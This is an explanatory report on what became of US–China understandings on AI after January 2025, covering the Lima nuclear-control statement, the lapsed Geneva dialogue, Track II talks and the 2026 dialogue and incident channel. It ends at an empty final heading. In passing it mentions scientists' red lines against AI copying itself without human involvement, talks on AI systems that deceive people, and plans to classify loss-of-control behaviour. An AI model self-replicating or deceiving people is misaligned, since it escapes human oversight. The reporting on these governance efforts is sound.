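# What happened to the Biden-era US–China understandings on AI after January 2025

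## What Washington and Beijing had agreed on AI by January 2025

Under President Joe Biden, the United States and China began to treat artificial intelligence as a separate diplomatic subject. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, met once in Geneva and co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, and their presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this was a treaty, and Donald Trump could keep, ignore or reject any of it when he returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025.

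Diplomats use "understanding" to mean a political commitment that has no legal force and may exist only in each side's own account of a meeting. The State Department's older *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* uses the word in roughly that sense and adds that such a commitment can still carry moral or political weight. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) also uses the word, listing the results of the last Biden–Xi meeting as "common understandings".

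### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California. Much of the meeting was about repairing relations. China had cut off high-level military contacts in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace. Biden announced three results that evening, as recorded in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023): renewed cooperation against the fentanyl trade, restored contacts between the two militaries, and a plan to bring experts together to discuss the risks and safety of AI.

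The two governments worked out less detail on AI than on fentanyl or military talks. They set up a working group on fentanyl, and their militaries resumed specific series of talks. For AI, neither government announced a date, a level of representation or an agenda.

Washington and Beijing also described the planned talks differently in their readouts, the summaries each government published of the meeting. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), AI takes up one sentence, which says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve safety through government talks. The corresponding line in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) says the presidents agreed to promote dialogue and cooperation in various areas, including government talks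 on AI, but does not mention risk or safety. Elsewhere in the Chinese text, Xi names AI, alongside climate change, as a field of common interest and complains that US export controls hold back China's technology. China's state news agency, Xinhua, published a separate item on the talks, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), which also does not state their purpose.

Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, trace what came next from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In date order:

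- **March 2024.** The UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on AI, its first on the subject. China was among 123 co-sponsors, the states that formally add their names to a draft before the Assembly adopts it.
- **14 May 2024.** US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the first official bilateral dialogue on AI.
- **July 2024.** The Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI, which the United States co-sponsored in turn.
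- **16 November 2024.** Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not made such a statement before.

### Where AI could enter a nuclear decision

AI could do many jobs in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The Lima statement rules out only software that makes the decision to launch, such as a system with authority to order a launch whenever the data meet its criteria. It does not rule out software that sorts satellite and radar data and flags a probable missile launch, because a person still reads the warning and chooses what to do. The distinction between informing a decision and making it is less clear in practice, because a leader with minutes to respond may have little to go on except what the software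 shows. Camp and Bachman at one point describe Lima as an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the presidents affirmed.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in the field, and he called the US–China statement a place to start.

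### What a new president had to do about them

Legally, nothing. The reasons differ a little with the form of the commitment, and the form also affects what would count as breaking it.

Each government put the Lima statement, a single sentence, in its own readout. Under the US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), an international agreement exists only if the parties intend their undertaking to be legally binding. The language must normally also be precise enough for someone to judge whether a party has performed. The regulation gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of one that is too vague. Affirming a need for human control is more concrete, but the statement doesn't define control, set a deadline or provide a way to check compliance. An oral deal can qualify as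 a binding agreement under the same rules, so the missing signature does not settle the matter. Intent matters most, and nothing in either readout suggests that Biden or Xi meant to create a legal duty.

Sullivan called the Lima understanding an "agreement" when he spoke to the press, but the United States has told the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, that it reserves "agree" and "agreement" for binding texts. The White House readouts use "affirmed". The Commission uses "agreement" more loosely. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the Commission's draft definition, which covers written agreements that do not, as such, create rights or obligations under international law. It is debatable whether two nearly identical sentences in two separate summaries amount to one written agreement. If they don't, the Lima understanding does not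 meet even that definition.

The US government also had little paperwork to undo at home. A president can enter a non-binding commitment without asking Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a 2022 law requires the State Department to send Congress the more important non-binding texts. But the implementing regulation exempts most outcomes of senior officials' meetings if the government publishes them within 30 days, and it treats most texts from the UN's regular work the same way. The White House published its Lima readout the same day. Unless a senior member of one of the foreign affairs committees requested the statement in writing, it probably never entered a file that a successor would have had to amend.

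A dialogue is even easier to abandon. Before the Geneva meeting, a senior US official quoted anonymously in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) described the talks as an exchange of views with no particular deliverables, whose results would influence future rounds. The official expected more meetings, but neither side had to hold one, so the dialogue could end if neither proposed a date.

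The UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, though their official text and permanent place in the record make them look more solid. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. States do not join a resolution, so they cannot withdraw from one. A new government that dislikes a resolution can ignore it or vote differently on a similar text later.

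The Assembly adopted both AI resolutions without a vote, which the UN calls consensus. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a state may dislike parts of a text but not enough to demand a vote. Roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass this way, so the absence of a vote is weak evidence about relations between Washington and Beijing. Co-sponsorship is stronger evidence, because a co-sponsor gives up the usual chance to explain its reservations after a consensus adoption, which the UN says is for states that did not sponsor the text.

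The US–China understandings on AI were what the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* calls political commitments, which are not binding under domestic or international law. Ending them required no formal revocation or withdrawal. By contrast, in January 2025 Trump needed another executive order to revoke Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a formal domestic instrument. A year later, his administration withdrew from more than 60 international agreements and organizations, including the UN's framework convention on climate change (Lawfare, 2026).

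The remaining deterrent to abandoning the understanding was the political damage it could cause. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), Xi warned in general terms that if the United States says one thing and does another, it will damage its own image and the trust between the two countries. It was unclear how much a new administration would care about keeping its predecessor's word. A reporter asked Sullivan on the day of the Lima meeting whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI understanding. "No, obviously not," he replied, though he expected some of Biden's work with China and with allies to continue in the natural course of things.

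### Survived, lapsed, disowned or replaced

Since no president had to cancel anything, later conduct is the only guide to what became of each understanding. There are four possibilities.

| Fate | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | The governments reaffirmed it or still practised it | Trump and Xi repeat the commitment; the same dialogue meets again |
| Lapsed | Nobody used it and nobody rejected it | No further meeting; no mention at summits where it would naturally come up |
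| Disowned | A government expressly rejected it, or contradicted it by an official act | A public repudiation; a UN vote against the same content |
| Replaced | A new instrument took over its function | A new dialogue, channel or statement that does the same job |

On his first day back in office, Trump issued a memorandum rejecting the OECD's global tax deal. *President Trump Begins Second Term by Withdrawing the United States*, a legal survey of his first moves, notes that the United States had only ever made a political commitment to the deal. The new administration was therefore willing to reject a non-binding understanding in writing when it wanted to. It issued no such memorandum on the AI understandings with China, which is weak evidence that it had no strong wish to repudiate them.

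Votes are harder to interpret, because a state may oppose a long resolution over one paragraph or because it objects to the UN handling the subject at all. The state's official reasons are in its explanation of vote. A vote against a text on human control of nuclear weapons contradicts the Lima statement if the state attacks the principle in its explanation, but may leave the principle intact if the state objects to the forum.

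Replacement and survival can also be hard to tell apart. A new dialogue with a different name, officials and agenda is a replacement if it serves the same purpose as the old one, even when neither government mentions the old one. An understanding may also lapse for a year and then be replaced, or one government may keep citing it after the other has stopped.

Silence is the hardest case to interpret. When Camp and Bachman published in April 2025, the Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the AI talks, and they could not tell whether it would. A new government takes months to fill posts and review policy, so early silence means very little. It means more each time the government passes up an easy chance to mention AI, such as when a summit readout covers related subjects but omits it.

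Whether outsiders can tell that a government has stopped keeping a commitment depends on what keeping it requires. A dialogue requires meetings, for which delegations travel and ministries publish readouts. A long gap is therefore decent evidence that the dialogue has lapsed, although officials can talk privately. The Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, requires no visible action. If a government leaves humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, outsiders cannot tell whether the statement is the reason. The United States had also made the same commitment in 2022, jointly with France and the United Kingdom, so an unchanged US nuclear policy after January 2025 could rest on that earlier pledge rather than on the Lima statement.

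## The Geneva dialogue and why it never met again

US and Chinese officials held their only government dialogue on AI on 14 May 2024. They talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). They never held a second round, partly because each delegation had come to discuss something the other wanted to avoid.

### Who went, and what they wanted

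The two governments took six months to arrange the talks that Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold the talks when they met in Beijing in April 2024, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's delegation. Two officials led the American one: Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council. According to the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs published in English, China sent people from its science and industry ministries, its internet regulator, its economic planning commission and the Communist Party's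 foreign affairs office. The readout also lists the US Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on advanced AI chips.

Neither government listed its defence ministry in its delegation, and neither of the two readouts mentions the military. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, which is hard to reconcile with those records. Military uses did come up, however, as the Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed a wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

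Washington wanted narrow talks. Before the meeting, a senior official told reporters that it would cover risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). US officials also stressed that they would not negotiate over American policies, Martina and Hunnicutt wrote. That ruled out bargaining over export controls. Four people who attended said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to the controls. The Chinese side also proposed joint research and development projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

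### Why the talks went badly

Several former officials and analysts blame the choice of delegates. Rush Doshi, who led the AI negotiations for the Biden administration, said Beijing limited what the talks could achieve by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) likewise contrasts American technical experts, who wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, with Chinese foreign policy specialists, who wanted the export controls lifted.

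This explanation is a little too simple. A diplomat led China's delegation, but it included the ministries and regulators that deal with AI at home, and one of the two American leaders came from the State Department. Yang's instructions on what to discuss probably mattered more than his job title.

Ryan Hass, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution who worked on a Xi state visit while in the US government, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. China-US Focus had reported months of preparation. Both accounts could be true if officials spent those months deciding whether to meet rather than what to discuss.

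Better preparation would have exposed the disagreement earlier, but it might not have resolved it. The obvious bargain was "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls on AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer notes that this idea was rejected in 2024, and he thinks Washington should reject it again. Without that bargain, the Americans were asking Chinese officials to spend a day on a problem those officials considered remote, while offering nothing on the problem they considered urgent.

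Jake Sullivan gives a similar account of Chinese thinking in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. He says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and that they found talk of losing control of AI abstract because China was concentrating on applying AI across its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed. Sullivan, Remler and Doshi all worked for the American side, and there is little record of the Chinese view of the meeting beyond the official readout.

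### Two readouts and no joint statement

The two governments published separate summaries on 15 May. The White House (2024) released a statement by National Security Council spokesperson Adrienne Watson, and the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department posted its summary on social media.

| | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
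| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other concerns of either side |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
| International rules | Build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role |
| What next | The United States affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open | Both sides reaffirmed that they would carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

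The complaints are the most specific part of either text, but they are still vague. Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant, as Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. Their Associated Press report mentioned China's use of AI in surveillance and some US lawmakers' worries about political deepfakes, but the readout mentions neither. The Chinese complaint clearly refers to export controls. How harsh it sounds depends on the translation. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government's website carried, uses the phrase "restrictions and repression".

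Washington and Beijing issued no joint statement and announced no agreed project, document or commitment. US officials had ruled these out in advance, according to Semafor, so their absence was not a failure by the officials' own standard. But the officials had expected further rounds, so whether a second meeting took place is the fairer test.

Neither readout gives a date for a second meeting. The Chinese text calls Geneva the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, which suggests that Beijing expected, or wanted to appear to expect, more meetings. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the session produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. He doesn't name those areas.

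### The second round that nobody scheduled

On 6 June 2024, about three weeks after the Geneva meeting, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said publicly that the Biden administration wanted to continue the dialogue. China-US Focus suggests that the two governments could usefully discuss, for example, how each country tries to align its most advanced AI systems with human values.

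The clearest commitment to a second round came from the Chinese side, after Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides agreed to hold another round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House (2024) readout of the same meeting does not mention a second round, only a discussion of "next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk. At the time, The Phnom Penh Post attributed the news of another round to Beijing alone.

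A phrase like "at an appropriate time" is noncommittal. The same two readouts mention a firmer plan for a call between the two militaries' theatre commanders, which the White House expected "in the near future". Neither government gave any timing for the AI talks.

It is unclear who first proposed a second round and who delayed it. No participant has described a proposed date that the other side turned down, and neither government has published an invitation or a refusal. Sullivan comes closest to an explanation in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, where he says that Xi and Wang had authorised the effort but felt much less urgency than the Americans and saw it as a long process. That would explain a slow pace, but it doesn't show that China refused to meet, and it comes from the official responsible for the American half of the effort.

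Two other things probably slowed the talks. The United States still had nothing to offer on export controls, so Chinese officials had little reason to hurry back. After August, the US presidential election was also near enough that Beijing could reasonably wait to see who won, although no Chinese official has given that as a reason.

The dialogue also had little bureaucracy to keep it going. Unlike the fentanyl and military talks, it needed a new political decision for each meeting. In 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still said that the two countries lacked the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop and carry out agreements on AI.

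US and Chinese officials kept talking about AI as they negotiated the sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that November. Sullivan writes that this took more than a year, so the negotiations must have begun before the Geneva meeting, and they concluded without a second round of the dialogue. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now researches AI governance, recalls that the two sides set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. The governments could evidently make progress on a single, well-defined question while the broader dialogue was stalled.

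By the time Trump took office on 20 January 2025, eight months had passed since the Geneva meeting, longer than the six months the governments had needed to arrange it from scratch. That gap is too short to prove that they had given up, especially in an election year. The dialogue is best described as dormant, because both governments still supported it on paper but had not set a date for another meeting.

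Sullivan says the incoming team did not seem particularly interested when he told them during the transition that they should pick up the dialogue. A week after the Geneva meeting, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, had warned in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that a Trump administration might suspend future talks. No further talks were scheduled when Trump took office.

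### January 2025 to April 2026

The two governments held no official AI dialogue in the first fifteen months of Trump's second term. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing confirms this in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, which dates the last one to May 2024 (Xiao, 2026). When reports of planned talks appeared in July 2026, Quartz (2026) noted that they would be the first under Trump.

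There is also no public record of either government issuing an invitation, refusing one or cancelling a meeting in those fifteen months. Officials may have raised the subject privately, but neither side announced any result.

The best opportunity to mention AI came on 30 October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi saw good potential for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration and telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and said the relevant departments should strengthen their dialogue. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) repeats the list.

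Xi's remark was a general expression of interest. In the Chinese text, he does not mention Geneva or propose a second round, and the text includes no reply from Trump on the subject. The ministry's account of what both presidents agreed lists the economy, trade, energy and "other fields".

The White House's fact sheet on the meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), does not mention AI. The omission means less than it would in a full account of the conversation, because the fact sheet is about a trade deal. Still, it covers semiconductors and export controls, and even gives the tonnage of soybeans that China would buy. An administration that wanted credit for restarting AI talks could have mentioned them there.

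According to the fact sheet, the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of companies already on its lists. In Geneva in 2024, American officials had refused to negotiate over such policies in an AI dialogue. Winning this concession in trade talks in 2025 gave Beijing less reason to pursue the subject through AI diplomacy.

People outside government kept calling for official talks to resume. In October 2025, participants in an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy drew up recommendations for both governments, including more communication between them (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). Sullivan made the case for senior-level AI diplomacy in January 2026. These calls had little support in Washington. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,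 said that almost no US policymakers favoured formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. His comment appeared in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, which also reported that officials were by then quietly exploring a new channel.

### What unofficial talks kept going

While the governments were silent, experts from the two countries kept meeting. These "Track II" meetings, as diplomats call them, involve scholars, scientists, business people and former officials who do not speak for their governments. By 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted 12 such meetings between China and the West, according to Kimmel.

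The longest-running unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. It began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, according to Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Private foundations pay for it, so neither government could end it by cutting a budget.

The Track II dialogue's main product is a glossary. If American and Chinese officials ever agree to restrict "autonomous weapons", they will need to know whether both sides mean the same machines. By early 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they had reached joint interpretations of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. When the group met in Munich in February 2024, it was working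 on basic terms such as "autonomy" and "lethality". Brookings and Tsinghua published the glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It presents the American and Chinese definitions side by side without reconciling them.

Another group, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists. At their Beijing session in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" AI should not cross, including copying itself without human involvement. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that deceive people. A separate dialogue drew on people with political connections. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, took part in its August 2024 session, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, helped lead the American side, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*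 (2024).

Such talks can influence governments, though it is hard to measure how much. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted one view that AI would probably not have been among the results of the Woodside summit without earlier Track II meetings. That is plausible because, as R. David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue notes in *From Geneva*, officials rarely have time to develop a new subject from scratch. He adds that governments can deny any connection with ideas they turn out to dislike.

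The same deniability means the experts cannot commit their governments to anything or say authoritatively what their governments intend. Sullivan values the unofficial talks but says nothing can substitute for direct contact between governments.

The experts also had trouble getting their work to policymakers. Li points out that no mechanism carries the glossary's definitions into the work of the US government's standards agency. Chinese research bodies tend to have closer ties to the state, so their ideas may reach officials faster, but Western participants can find it hard to tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or an official one.

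A small survey by Kimmel suggests that people in the unofficial talks are also more hopeful than those who have negotiated for a government. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial AI safety work to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were less optimistic on nearly every topic. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The thirteen respondents were recruited largely through Kimmel's own contacts and can't represent either community. Still, the former officials' doubts fit what happened in Geneva, where the Americans had valuable topics to discuss and the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss something else.

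### Verdict: lapsed

The Geneva dialogue lapsed, though neither government disowned it. It never met again, and unofficial talks do not count as a meeting. The closest either government came to disowning it was a speech at the UN Security Council in September 2025, in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. But he was opposing international control, which a government can do while still talking to Beijing.

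The lapse began under Biden. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a "two year freeze" that ended with the announcement of new talks in May 2026, which dates its start to the Geneva meeting. Trump's team inherited a dialogue with no date, agenda or agreed purpose. A more interested administration might still have revived it in 2025, when Xi was naming AI as a field for cooperation. Trump's team did not try until the spring of 2026, when scheduling had become a much less plausible explanation for the pause.

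## The AI dialogue and incident channel announced in 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, two years after the only session of the Geneva dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue, and their trade negotiators discussed AI in New York on 20 September. When the presidents met again at the White House four days later, they also agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. By early December the two governments had said very little about how the dialogue or the channel would work.

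### Beijing, May 2026: one side announces a dialogue

Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in response to a reporter's question that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House had not formally announced such a dialogue.

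Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed it informally, though Bessent sounded keener. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails for AI, Trump said "that could be", then that guardrails were hard to propose to a competitor, and finally that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent said on CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful models.

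*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that this emphasis on non-state actors made the talks easier to accept. Criminals who use an advanced model to disrupt the financial system threaten both countries, so the two governments could discuss them without discussing limits on each other. Bessent also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Beijing, which wants the United Nations to lead on AI rules, was unlikely to welcome that.

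Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke for the United States on AI, possibly because he led the American trade team. Fudan University points out that the two countries' trade teams had already been discussing AI before the visit, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had moved to a part-time advisory role in March.

As at Woodside in 2023, neither government gave a date, an agenda or a list of participants. The two governments took four months to arrange a discussion.

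### New York, September 2026: AI joins the trade talks

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) repeated the report and described the talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

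The talks took place on Sunday 20 September at the Manhattan headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and they mostly discussed economic issues. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, puts an expiring trade truce at the top of the agenda and mentions American pressure over rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), says about AI only that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

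In the AI discussion, Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither government has said how long the discussion lasted or whether any AI specialists took part.

On 24 September a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson described the exchange in grander terms, as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That mechanism is the regular series of trade negotiations, which had reached its eighth round. The Chinese text, in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, adds that the vice-premier and Bessent took part as the lead officials for each side.

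The ministry used "first" to mean the first dialogue within the trade mechanism, and the Washington Examiner used it to mean the first under Trump. Both uses are consistent with the Geneva meeting having taken place in 2024.

### Washington, September 2026: two versions of the outcome

Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September. Xi urged that AI stay under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A dialogue and a warning line fit both positions because they don't limit what a country may build.

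The two governments published their results separately. The White House posted its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at about 11:30 p.m. on Friday 25 September. A Yonhap report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese version on 26 September in a four-sentence bulletin, *Urgent* (2026).

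| | White House fact sheet | Xinhua bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two countries "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November" |
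| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI-related incidents" |

The texts are much closer to each other than the two Geneva readouts were, and neither contains complaints about the other side. The wording of the purpose is almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated it. The word "benefits" is new, and it leaves room for Chinese proposals such as joint research as well as American worries about risk.

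The most visible difference is the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and he has said that all US documents will use his term. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. But Xinhua's bulletin uses "AI" throughout, and China's foreign ministry also used "AI" two days later. Either Xi agreed to a term that his officials then ignored, or the White House overstated what he had accepted.

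Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities, and no one has claimed to have had an incident with one. The White House uses the term as a synonym for AI, so an "SI incident" is presumably any serious AI incident. But neither government has published a definition, so an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning through the incident channel could read the American wording narrowly.

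A smaller difference is that the American wording, "by November", would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording, "in November", would not. Yonhap took the reference to November to mean the next meeting between Trump and Xi, which was already due in Shenzhen that month.

Both texts refer to the "next" session, which means that both governments thought one had already taken place. They almost certainly meant New York. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry had led China's delegation in Geneva, but its spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

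### What the two sides planned for November

The fullest Chinese description of the plans comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations says the two sides had very little time in September, so they intended to deal with specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian then suggests three such problems.

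The most basic suggestion was a shared way of grading risks. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major risk, and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control, before they could agree on when to use the incident channel. They would also have to settle which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to do so. According to the account, the channel cannot remain a verbal promise. The last suggestion was to bring more countries into the discussion, a long-standing Chinese aim.

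These were a commentator's suggestions, and the Chinese government did not publish them as an agenda. They are still useful as a list of what the September agreement left open.

Bessent gave the American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue, and he named three things he expected from it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech, and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reprints the quotations.

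- **Testing before release.** The two sides would exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before companies release them.
- **Human judgment.** They would do the same "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".
- **Alerts.** They would have a direct channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

The first two items are exchanges of know-how. If American officials explain how they test a model for hacking ability, Chinese officials may learn something, but no company in either country has to run the test. Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri addressed this gap in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. That would be much harder to negotiate, because it would mean comparing obligations instead of methods.

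Bessent's phrase about human judgment is also broad enough to cover both a company's decision to let a model act without supervision and a general's decision to fire a weapon. The published excerpts do not narrow its meaning.

The alert channel was the most concrete item, but it was still unfinished. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency, quotes Bessent as saying that the two governments were setting it up so that either could promptly warn the other. In September, Berkowitz noted that nobody knew what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Almost two months later, little had changed, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after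 an alert.

Most of what is known about the November plans comes from one American official. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner as Bessent. He called for more cooperation in trade, technology and other fields, according to a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). The report includes no Chinese plan for the AI talks.

### Did the November exchange take place?

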